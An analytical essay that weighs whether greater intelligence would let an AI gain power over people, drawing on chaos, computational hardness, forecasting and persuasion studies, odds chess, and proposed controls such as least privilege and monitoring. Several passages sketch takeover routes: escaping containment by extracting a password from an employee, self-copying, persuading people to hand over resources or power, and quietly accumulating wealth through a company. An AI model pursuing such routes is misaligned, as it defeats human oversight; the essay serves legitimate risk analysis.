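Yudkowsky responded to the Riemann proof by predicting that the same methods would "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". He was particularly worried that this includes making better AI. But *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that such ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. In that case, a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

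The Epoch AI test is a problem for Yudkowsky's prediction, at least in the short run, because anyone can test whether a training method works. Progress seems to depend on whether tests are fast and cheap enough to run thousands of times. Some activities useful in a conflict have such tests. Someone trying to break into a computer system can practise on a copy and see whether the attempt worked. Someone writing propaganda can send different versions to different people and count the replies. AI's progress in mathematics is probably a better guide to how well it will do at these activities than at, for example, holding a coalition together.

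Wars and negotiations are different because each happens once, the other side reacts, and historians may still disagree a century later about why it ended as it did. AlphaGo also faced an opponent who reacted, but it could first play millions of practice games under the same rules. An AI can't practice wars that way, so it would have to rely on simulations, which may be wrong in ways that matter, or on abilities that carry over from other work. Whether they carry over depends on whether one underlying ability governs many kinds of performance, and a proof about prime numbers isn't enough to establish that.

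This is only partly reassuring, because people also have to learn politics from a few unrepeatable cases and are often bad at it. An AI in a conflict would only need to judge plans somewhat better than its opponents do, which doesn't require the kind of certainty that Lean provides or the best possible plan.

We also can't learn from mathematics how often people would fail to recognise a dangerous plan in advance, which is the sense of "cannot discover" that matters most for anyone inspecting an AI's proposals. A proof contains everything needed to confirm it, but whether a plan for winning an election or a war works depends on how other people behave. Go is a better guide, because the commentators in Seoul had to judge move 37 before they could see its consequences. Some of them thought it was a mistake, even though they could see the whole position and had years of experience with the game.

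## How far any intelligence could exceed ours

Headroom, the gap between human performance at a task and the best performance possible, varies greatly from task to task. People had played Go for many centuries before AlphaGo showed how much they had missed. Tic-tac-toe has no headroom because people already play it perfectly, so no program can play it better.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives two reasons why a superintelligence might not do much better than people at a task. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe. Or it may be so hard that even a superintelligence couldn't do it well. For example, a superintelligence calling a fair coin before the toss would be right half the time, the same as a person.

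Chess left a lot of room to improve on the best human play. Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at about 2,882, while the program Komodo had reached 3,358 by 2016. According to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the essayist Gwern, that gap means Komodo would score about 94% against Carlsen at his best. The ratings don't show how much better than Komodo a player could be, because they only compare existing players with each other. For most tasks that matter in a conflict, such as running an economy or persuading a general to change sides, we have no superhuman program to compare ourselves with.

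The alternative is to look for limits that would apply to any mind. The two main candidates are chaos, which limits prediction, and computational hardness, which limits calculation.

### The limit from chaos

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the position of everything in the universe and all the forces acting on it, and so could calculate the whole future. Heninger and Johnson reply that no mind can measure anything perfectly, and that in a chaotic system even a tiny error grows exponentially until it ruins the prediction.

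Heninger (2023) uses pinball as an example. Each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, so an error that started at the size of an atom is as large as a disk. Better instruments can't help much, since quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at about the atomic scale.

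The weather is chaotic too. Suppose that forecast errors double every day, and that today's forecasts are useful for ten days. If we make our measurements twice as precise, the initial error is halved and takes one more day to grow as large as before. Measurements a thousand times more precise therefore add about ten days, because doubling ten times multiplies an error by 1,024. Measurements a million times more precise add about 20 days.

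The real atmosphere may be even harder to predict. In detailed physical simulations, very small errors grow much faster than large ones, so each improvement in precision extends the forecast by less than the last. If the first halving of the error added a day, the next half a day, the next a quarter, and so on, no amount of precision would add two days. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, and it is the main reason they have long put the limit on detailed forecasts at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites a 2019 estimate that starting with a tenth of today's error would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to only about 15 days.

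### How far ahead AI can forecast the weather

AI has already disproved one pessimistic estimate. Researchers once calculated that forecasting from past weather alone would take about 10^30 years of records. AI models trained on about 40 years of records now beat the best physics-based models on many measures, according to Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. The old calculation applied only to forecasters who look for a past day almost identical to today and see what happened next, though people had taken it as a limit on every method. Neural networks don't need such a match because they learn more general patterns.

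The two-week limit has held up better. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that its model can give an extra day of warning. That is valuable to anyone in the cyclone's path, but if errors double daily, halving the initial error would give the same gain.

Vonich and Hakim tested whether the limit is real. They took GraphCast, an AI weather model, and adjusted the starting conditions of its forecasts for 2020 until the forecasts matched what had happened. The error at ten days fell by 86%, and the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days. Forecasters can't use this method because it requires knowing the weather in advance. But Vonich and Hakim argue that if a starting point exists from which a forecast stays accurate for nearly a month, the large-scale weather must be at least that predictable.

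The adjustments may also have worked by cancelling out GraphCast's own mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same adjusted starting conditions to a different model, Pangu-Weather, the error after four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. So much of the improvement probably isn't evidence about the atmosphere.

Another reason for caution is that AI weather models mostly lack the butterfly effect. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent models and found that they reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors poorly. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which leave out small, fast-changing weather. The models learn a thunderstorm's average effect on the surrounding weather without tracking each storm. A version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days,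 while a version that moves one hour at a time shows something more like the butterfly effect and is useful for only two days.

These models therefore forecast well by ignoring detail, but that also makes them poor evidence of how far ahead anyone could forecast the weather. GraphCast's simulated weather may be predictable for a month because it is smoother than real weather. Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that small-scale errors may have little effect on large-scale weather. If so, the two-week limit was wrong for all forecasters.

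Beyond two weeks, forecasters mostly predict odds, such as the chance that a week will be unusually cold. Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*, trained a system to correct other models' recurring errors. In autumn 2025 it came first for temperature, rainfall and air pressure in an international contest for forecasts three and four weeks ahead. Paul (2026), in *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast*, presents the work as a challenge to 50 years of chaos theory, but the scores are modest. On a scale where 0 means no better than historical averages and 1 means perfect, the system roughly doubled a leading AI model's average score, from 0.03 to about 0.06. In the contest, the models of all six official forecasting centres predicted rainfall less well than historical averages did.

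Heninger and Johnson had already allowed for this kind of progress. They accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable when its details aren't, and that a superintelligence might be better than humans at finding those statistics.

### Getting by without predicting

Some people are much better at pinball than others, even though nobody can predict a game. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* explained that experts try to keep the ball where they can control it. If a player catches the ball on a flipper after three bounces, the prediction error has grown only 125-fold, and the next shot starts afresh. A player therefore needs to predict only as far as the next chance to correct the ball's path. People can also prepare for events they can't predict, as when they put up a roof without knowing whether it will rain in six weeks.

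Heninger and Johnson suspect that chaos in the brain makes some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. This is a good reason to doubt stories in which an AI scripts someone's life months in advance, but it is less reassuring about an AI that can watch how people respond. Con artists manipulate people without knowing what they will say next, and a scammer who sends a million emails can succeed without knowing which hundred people will reply.

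Sotala (2016) argues in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that an AI could adapt to events faster and better than its opponents, even though no mind could make a single plan that covers every possibility. A chess expert likewise wins without planning the whole game at the first move. Sotala also sees no reason why the limits of prediction should lie near the human level. Human brains were constrained by the size of the birth canal and the food people could find, and neither constraint is related to how predictable the world is.

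His best evidence comes from a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which participants estimated the chances of events such as Greece leaving the EU. The best of them, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, were more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. They apparently did this in a few hours a day, without secret information. If political uncertainty doubled as regularly as errors do in the weather example, tripling the horizon this way would be very hard.

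The tournament shows that most forecasters were well below the ceiling, but not how far below it the superforecasters were. In an earlier study, Tetlock found that experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein took to mean that the task was impossible. Sotala points out that whether a forecast is possible depends on the forecaster's tools. Weather forecasting once relied mostly on guesswork, and became a skill only after meteorologists developed better theories. So there may be a lot of room for improvement in forecasting politics a year ahead and almost none 50 years ahead, but nobody has measured either.

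### The limit from computational hardness

Even a mind with perfect information might not have time to work out what to do with it. Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research lab, argues this in Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. He complains that "intelligence" has no precise meaning, so nobody can prove theorems about it. But computer scientists can prove how hard a problem is, and their proofs apply to every solver, however clever.

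Suppose a driver has to visit 20 towns and return to the starting point, and wants to know whether any route is shorter than 1,000 kilometres. The driver can check a suggested route by adding up 20 distances. Finding one is harder, because there are about 61 quadrillion possible routes. A computer that tried a billion a second would take nearly two years to try them all. With 30 towns, it would take about 140 trillion years.

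This problem is NP-complete, which means that anyone can check a proposed answer quickly, and that a quick method for solving it would provide a quick method for every other problem whose answers are quick to check. "Quick" here means in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. Some methods are much better than trying every route, but no known method is quick in this sense. Whether a quick method exists is the P versus NP question. Aaronson, in *P vs. NP for Dummies*, puts it informally as whether trying the possibilities one by one is sometimes essentially the best anyone can do.

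Adams suggests using hard problems as obstacles for AI, much as cryptographers use them to keep messages secret. Even if nobody builds such obstacles, he thinks hard problems are so common in ordinary life that they will limit any AI, just as they limit us.

Extra computing power can help as little here as it does with weather forecasting. If each extra switch in a 3-SAT problem doubled the work, a computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more switches in the same time. This is a reason to doubt that a superintelligence could work out every consequence of every possible action.

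But a better method can do far more than a faster computer. With 420 billion steps, a computer could handle 38 switches by trying every setting, or 100 by using the best method known in August 2026. A superintelligence would presumably be good at finding better methods.

### What hardness leaves open

Most results about hardness concern exact answers in the worst case. Real problems are often easier than the worst case, and people seldom need an exact answer. Gwern notes that computers have found the shortest possible route through 85,900 places. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest. On a 1,000-kilometre delivery round, that would add less than 500 metres.

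People can also change a problem to make it easier, so a proof that the original problem is hard doesn't rule out getting the result they want. Gwern mentions warehouses where the owners paint lines on the floor for robots to follow, because the robots drive less skilfully than people would.

A limit on both human and machine intelligence doesn't determine the gap between them. Go on a large enough board is at least as hard, in the technical sense, as the van driver's problem, and no program plays even the ordinary game perfectly. AlphaGo still beat Lee Sedol, because Lee couldn't play perfectly either. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Aaronson argues similarly that to take over the world, robots would need only better rules of thumb than ours, not a fast way to solve every hard problem.

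Many of the limits are also conjectures. Adams admits that nobody has proved that NP-complete problems have no quick solution, but he accepts it because all serious researchers do. Computer scientists also widely accepted the Exponential Time Hypothesis until AI refuted it in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers had assumed it, according to Geekweek. The refutation should make us a little less confident about other limits whose main support is that clever people have failed to get past them.

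It shouldn't make us much less confident about this one. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* points out that the new 3-SAT algorithm does not run in polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open. Adams also needs a much weaker claim than the hypothesis. He needs the work to grow faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, and the new algorithm is compatible with that.

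Cryptography is Adams's most promising example, since its hard problems do stop people from reading each other's messages, but only if the attacker has to solve them. Gwern lists how the American intelligence agency NSA got around them, according to the documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. It intercepted computers in the post and implanted bugs in them, stole keys, and tapped the private cables between Google's data centres. An AI behind an unbreakable code might likewise look for an employee with the password. To contain it completely, somebody would have to show that every way out involves a hard problem, and no one knows how to show that getting the password from an employee does.

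*10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and denies that complexity theory has any practical bearing on the limits of AI, which seems too strong. A reader of Gwern's essay on LessWrong defended complexity as a decent rule of thumb, since sorting a list really is easy and simulating quantum mechanics really is hard. The reader thought it worked best for typical cases and approximate answers. We could learn more about an AI's prospects from results of that kind, but nobody has them for winning a war or taking over a company.

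### When a small advantage matters

Chaos and hardness both suggest diminishing returns to intelligence, where each further improvement is harder to make or achieves less. For example, suppose a courier delivers 1,000 parcels a day and gets 90% of the addresses right. Raising this to 99% gets 90 more parcels a day to the right address. Raising it to 99.9% adds nine more, and 99.99% adds about one. Each step may be equally difficult, but the gains soon become too small for customers to notice.

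A small advantage can decide a contest, because the result depends on who does better. A sprinter who is 1% faster than everyone else wins every gold medal. In June 1944, Allied forecasters spotted a short break in the storms over the English Channel, and the invasion of Normandy went ahead. German forecasters expected the bad weather to last, and Erwin Rommel, who commanded the defences, had gone home for his wife's birthday. The Allies had more weather reports from the Atlantic, so their advantage was mainly in information. One extra day of foresight is a small gain from doubling precision, but it can matter a great deal if the enemy doesn't have it.

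Sotala quotes figures that fit this pattern from a long-running American study of gifted children, all in roughly the top 1% for ability. Among the lowest quarter, 20% earned doctorates, compared with 32% of the highest quarter. Only 0.4% of the lowest quarter got tenured jobs at the top 50 American universities, compared with 3% of the highest. The highest quarter were therefore 1.6 times as likely to get a doctorate, but more than seven times as likely to get one of those jobs. The number of top jobs is more or less fixed, so candidates have to beat each other to get one. Ability probably doesn't explain all the difference, since some of the children may have wanted academic careers more.

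Small advantages can also accumulate. Gwern calculates that a program with a 94% chance of winning each game against Carlsen would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Even a side with only a 55% chance of winning each round would be very likely to win a contest decided by who wins more rounds, if there were enough rounds.

| Rounds | Chance that the better side wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 59% |
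| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

Stock trading and looking for flaws in software are both contests with many rounds. An AI with a slight advantage at either could expect to come out well ahead, provided that its mistakes are not all the same. Investment returns also compound, so a fund that earns 1% a year more than its rivals will be about twice their size after 70 years.

Gwern points out that people are the product of diminishing returns. A human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, but this doesn't make people 113 times better at tasks such as catching mice. Each extra neuron presumably added less as brains grew. People still gained control of the planet, though this also took thousands of years of accumulated knowledge.

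The figures in the table hold only if the weaker side keeps playing under the same rules. People who notice they are losing money to a better trader can stop trading, and a company that keeps losing data can disconnect its computers. The better side also may not get to play all its rounds. If its opponents would switch it off after it lost the first one, its chance of winning is only 55%.

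## Whether finding better solutions gives power over people

Skill at a game doesn't give someone the power to end it. Much of the power people have outside games is also something skill doesn't provide: keys, passwords, money, votes and other people who will do what they ask. Patel argues that discussions of AI keep confusing intelligence with this kind of power.

Patel noticed the problem when he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals, and someone asked whether Donald Trump was therefore the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. He makes the same point with the example of Stalin. The most powerful people are not the most intelligent if intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the sort that helps people rotate shapes in their heads. Patel suspects that extreme power correlates with this skill even less than with height.

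The risk argument has a problem under either definition of intelligence. If intelligence means getting what you want, a superintelligence would be powerful, but training a model to write code may not bring it much closer to superintelligence. If intelligence means abstract reasoning, training clearly produces more of it, but as Patel says, "The physicists are not running the world." He accepts that an AI could seek power and that a digital mind could have whatever skills Trump has, but he thinks developers aren't training those skills.

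In his view, power comes mostly from authority and trust, which allow one person to get many others to cooperate. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives him authority. Games like Go and Diplomacy give a misleading picture of power because their designers made winning depend almost entirely on strategic reasoning.

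Intelligence can help people gain power even if the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent. Similarly, height helps a great deal in basketball, though the best players aren't the tallest people in the world. Gaining power also takes ambition, charm and luck, so the most powerful person is unlikely to rank first in intelligence or any other single factor. One of Patel's readers made the case that intelligence matters by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president.

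### Three claims in one step

The dominance step says that the more intelligent side can prevail. Applied to AI, it runs together three claims:

1. An AI would find better plans than people can.
2. It would have the means to carry them out.
3. People would fail to stop it.

People who find good solutions can easily lack the means to profit from them. For example, Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine, an extremely valuable solution, but died in poverty.

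The solution-finding definition supports the claim that a more intelligent AI could find better plans than people can, where better plans exist. It doesn't imply that the AI would have the money, machinery or allies to carry them out. It slightly supports the claim that people would fail to stop an AI, because they may not recognise a dangerous plan in advance. But people may be able to block a plan without understanding it, as a jailer can hold a prisoner who is much more intelligent than he is.

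All three claims can follow from the goal-achievement definition, but only if it already counts winning conflicts with people as part of intelligence. If intelligence means abstract reasoning, even the claim about plans is doubtful, because a plan to win an election depends on knowing what voters are like.

### Whether AI can foresee results as well as experts

Choosing between plans requires forecasting what each would lead to. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench generates some questions from economic and other data and takes others from prediction markets. On the market questions, which often concern one-off events, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median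 forecast.

The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems were catching up with superforecasters' past performance. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' work.

A live comparison gave nearly the same result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that luck could easily explain (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The professionals had won by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. By early 2026, their lead was 1.25 points according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, with a 95% confidence interval running from a 4.87-point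 lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots.

AI systems also came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world, and the cup covers only about four months, so it doesn't test forecasts several years ahead.

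A planner also needs conditional forecasts, which most of these contests don't include. Comparing plans means answering many questions like "If we publish these documents, will the government fall?" rather than just "Will the government fall?" Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions about a year before November 2026, when experts still thought it was behind the top superforecasters but expected it to improve gradually.

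So far AI has mostly matched good human forecasts at much greater speed. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, attributes AI's advantage to speed and capacity. A model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. The company's system read election results in Amharic on the website of Ethiopia's electoral board to answer one question. A person with a translator and enough time could have done the same. But speed is enough to meet the mildest sense of "cannot discover", because a forecast is useless if it arrives after the decision.

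Good forecasts can also make money. One developer at the same company turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so we can infer little from it about what a typical AI trader would earn. A rival firm's AI had made 6% since June on $100,000. People owned the winnings in both cases.

### Where human power came from

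The usual argument that intelligence brings power compares people with other apes. People are weaker than chimpanzees and have brains built from much the same parts, yet people decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests, and chimpanzees cannot stop them. If a fairly modest change in the brain gave people this power, another change of similar size might give more intelligent minds the same power over us.

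Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, thinks this argument credits individual intelligence with what culture has achieved. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an ordinary American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do more because other people passed on their discoveries, and because systems such as banking and the internet help strangers work together. Grace adds that even today, geniuses live more or less like everyone else.

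The comparison also leaves out population size. There are about eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. For most of our species' history, people had roughly the brains they have now but lived in small bands and controlled very little. Farming and medicine caused this difference in population, and both took many generations to develop.

Defenders can answer that chimpanzees have lived near farmers for a long time without taking up farming. Culture accumulates only in minds that can learn it and add to it, so the ability to build a culture may be the difference that matters. An AI also wouldn't need to repeat this slow accumulation, because it can start by reading most of what people have written. Grace partly agrees, and guesses that AI will be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating. But she notes that people also learn by living in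 a society and copying its customs, and an AI might not get this from reading the internet.

A bigger weakness of the ape comparison is that people design AI, supply its electricity and inspect its plans, while chimpanzees had no such control over people. The comparison shows how badly things can go for a less intelligent species without that control, but it can't show how much the control protects people.

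Grace also gives examples of intelligence not bringing control. Elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them. By the estimates she cites, people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is a benefit but doesn't put them in charge of the world. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in world affairs.

Patel also draws on the economist Garett Jones's work, which shows that a person's IQ predicts their income only modestly, but a country's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the country does. Smarter societies save more, cooperate more and can organise projects as complicated as making semiconductors. Britain gained an empire partly because it had many people like Trevithick, even though some of them got little out of it. The national correlation is hard to interpret, since rich countries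 also have better schools and nutrition, which raise test scores. Still, it suggests that AIs may gain power collectively. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in the ordinary capitalist way, without any single AI outthinking the world.

### Many copies working quickly

One reader of Patel's essay thought this picture shouldn't reassure anyone. People on the savannah are powerful only in large enough groups, and an AI can become a group by copying itself. Unlike people, the copies can pass memories directly to each other.

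This reply also answers much of Grace's argument about scale. She points out that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, and that adding John von Neumann, one of the century's greatest mathematicians, didn't reduce it to an afternoon. She concludes that we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat smarter than von Neumann to do so either. But if the project took three years, it required 300,000 person-years of work. A hundred thousand copies of the AI, each working ten times as fast as a person, would do that much work in under four months.

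That figure assumes the work is all thinking. But most of the project's workers built and ran enormous plants, and physical steps such as the setting of concrete take the same time however fast anyone thinks. The copies would also need many chips, which other people own. Grace therefore treats the total amount of AI thinking as an empirical question. All the world's AI probably couldn't take over if it amounted to slightly more than one von Neumann, but it probably could if it amounted to a million modern civilisations. The outcome also depends heavily on how much of that thinking the AI could devote to its own goals instead of its owners' work.

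More minds don't always produce better plans. In the summer forecasting contest, a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points per question, a much larger margin than the ten best bots lost by. The 274 bots varied greatly in quality. Copies of one excellent system wouldn't, but they would tend to make the same mistakes.

For some problems, having more people hardly helps. Grace notes that if nobody can solve a particularly hard mathematical problem, then human society can't solve it either. An AI only slightly better than the best mathematician might therefore surpass all of humanity on such a problem. Finding a crucial weakness in an encryption system could be a problem of this sort, unlike building ten thousand drones, where more people would help.

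### Chess with a rook missing

Chess can measure how far a player's skill makes up for missing pieces. Volunteers have adapted Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine about as strong as Stockfish, to play people after giving up a piece at the start. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 slow games in which Leela began without a rook. Leela played at blitz speed on a home computer, handled up to 12 games at once, and scored 71%.

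| Leela's handicap | Opponent's time | Opponent | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 17 players, most of them masters or strong juniors | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Knight | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Joel Benjamin | Lost 3.5 to 4.5 |
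| Knight | Blitz | Hikaru Nakamura | Won 14 to 2 |
| Queen, in return for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong | Lost 14 to 20 |

From these games, Leela Chess Zero estimates that in slow chess an extra rook would give a player rated 2,400 an even match, while an extra knight would do the same for a grandmaster rated 2,600. An engine of Leela's strength is rated above 3,600, according to VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*. So a knight is worth very roughly 1,000 rating points. Without the extra knight, the usual formula gives the 2,600 player about one point in every 300 games. (Engines and people rarely play rated games against each other, so the numbers are loose.)

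No definition of intelligence specifies how much skill makes up for a given disadvantage in resources, and the amount also depends heavily on time. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that at rook odds, moving from blitz to slow chess improves human play by about 600 rating points. In the challenge where Leela gave up a queen for a knight, even one extra second per move helped people noticeably. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Xiong was the only grandmaster to finish ahead, despite a losing record on his first day. Nakamura, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, lost a match at rook odds by 9.5 to 4.5, and Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura was surprised to lose.

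People who won tended to simplify the game. Benjamin won his first two games by keeping the pawns locked together, a kind of position that engines have long handled badly. Once ahead in the match, he accepted draws from winning positions. In Jerusalem, the winners exchanged pieces until they reached endgames they knew how to win, while Leela did best when it kept the board chaotic. Winners still had to play very accurately. Nobody in Jerusalem won a game with an accuracy score below 97%, and some people lost with scores of 90% or more.

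The chess engine Leela, which no person could beat on equal terms, had to learn how to play at a disadvantage. With its ordinary programming, it started each game of a fast match without one of its knights and lost to the grandmaster David Navara by 7 to 3. After its developers adapted it to handicap games, it beat another grandmaster, Awonder Liang, by 9.5 to 4.5. A newly built AI might also do badly in a real conflict if it started at a disadvantage, at least until it had practised.

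The results suggest that people shouldn't count on a moderate advantage in resources, especially if they have to react quickly. But an AI might start with far less than a chess player who is missing a rook. Leela still had a queen, and its opponents had to take turns and couldn't bring in extra pieces. An AI confined to a data centre might have no resources until it persuaded somebody to lend it some. Politics consists mostly of this kind of persuasion, which chess doesn't test because pieces can't change sides.

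### Persuading people to help

If power comes from getting people to cooperate, skill at persuasion could turn intelligence into power. A general ability to find solutions might include finding words that will change a particular person's mind. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people being persuaded. In the experiments on political attitudes, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a chat about something unrelated.

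| Persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 human debaters included four world champions. They averaged eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Forty-three of them were also coached in two four-hour sessions, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place. None of the human persuaders, coached or not, had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to people in the various human groups.

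The AI's advantage came from the amount it could write. It answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, though anyone using AI to win an argument would leave the limit off. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and accurate claims worked no better than inaccurate ones. The AI apparently found more arguments in the time available, rather than arguments the debaters couldn't have found.

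In an earlier test, reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots also moved opinions more than a human advocate did, by an average of 0.203 scale points compared with 0.135. That test was less fair to people, because the advocate appeared in a video lasting 30 to 60 seconds and could not answer objections, while the chatbots could.

AI could also persuade people to give small amounts of money. In another of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to an AI increased the average donation by about 21p, while talking to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by about 7p.

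Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months. Someone who wanted a single vote or password might need only a few minutes of agreement, but the kind of authority Patel describes has to last, as when people obey a government year after year without needing a new argument each time.

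The people in these experiments had also agreed, for pay, to talk to a stranger about a subject in which they had little at stake. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an AI might not be able to reach the people it wanted to persuade, and might do worse against someone the audience already trusted. But an AI that talks to the same person every day could renew its effect and perhaps earn trust, though nobody has yet measured how much difference that would make.

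### Whether people would stop it

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming a rival species. They call intelligence and superintelligence "slippery concepts" that have clouded people's reasoning (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), and they want to replace "intelligence" with two ideas, capability and power. An extremely capable AI could have little power because people had given it little. Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

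Their proposed controls don't depend on giving AI good goals. They include audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when something goes wrong, and the rule of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access it needs for its job. Least privilege applies directly to the claim about means. An AI that can read a company's accounts but can't make payments must find a way to get that permission before it can steal money.

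Distinguishing capability from power is useful, but it doesn't show that capable systems will remain without power. Companies give AI systems access to money and computers because this makes the systems more useful. According to the critical reply *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that their account of the division of labour doesn't apply to superintelligence, which they regard as incoherent in its usual form. For anyone who thinks the idea is coherent, this leaves open whether the same controls would work on a superintelligence.

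Grace gives two reasons why people might keep up with AI. People will have AI tools too, so the right comparison is between an independent AI and a person using the latest software. An AI artist in late 2022 would have been vastly faster than a human artist of 2015, but hardly faster than a person using that year's image generators. People may also refuse to hire an AI whose values they can't check, even if it is slightly better at the job.

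A reader of Grace's essay replied that if AI is better than a person, then two AIs working together are better than an AI and a person, because the person slows everyone down, like a debater who insists on retyping an AI's messages. This is convincing for quick exchanges. Grace thinks people using AI tools would be at less of a disadvantage in large, slow decisions, where stopping to consult a tool adds little delay. A person who stays involved can also say no, though a persuasive AI may be able to change their mind. Grace's account of how such controls might fail includes AIs that movingly claim to be an oppressed minority, and a constant danger that people will believe them and hand over power.

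She also tests the risk argument by applying it to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from most people's, they do things no individual could, and they seek power. By the same reasoning, they should have taken control of the future, yet governments still more or less restrain them. One difference is that corporations consist of people, who can leak documents, go on strike or leave. A company staffed by AI would have fewer people who could refuse an order.

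The faster an AI could gain power, the less time people would have to respond. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* takes the term "privilege escalation" from computer security, where it means gaining more access to a system than its owner allowed. The essay suggests that power normally grows in proportion to the power someone already has, much as money earns interest. A sufficiently superior intelligence might instead gain power suddenly, for instance by inventing machines that could rapidly cover the planet with solar panels. But the essay doubts that any individual in history has gained so much power so quickly.

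Without such a jump, an AI would need to grow faster than everyone else for a long time. Suppose it starts with a thousandth of the resources that people control, and that people's resources grow by 3% a year. If the AI's resources grow by 20% a year, it will take about 45 years to catch up. If they double every year, it will take a little over ten. In either case people would have years to act, but they would first have to notice that the AI controlled those resources. On paper, its money and machines would probably belong to a company, which investors would find very attractive for most of that time.
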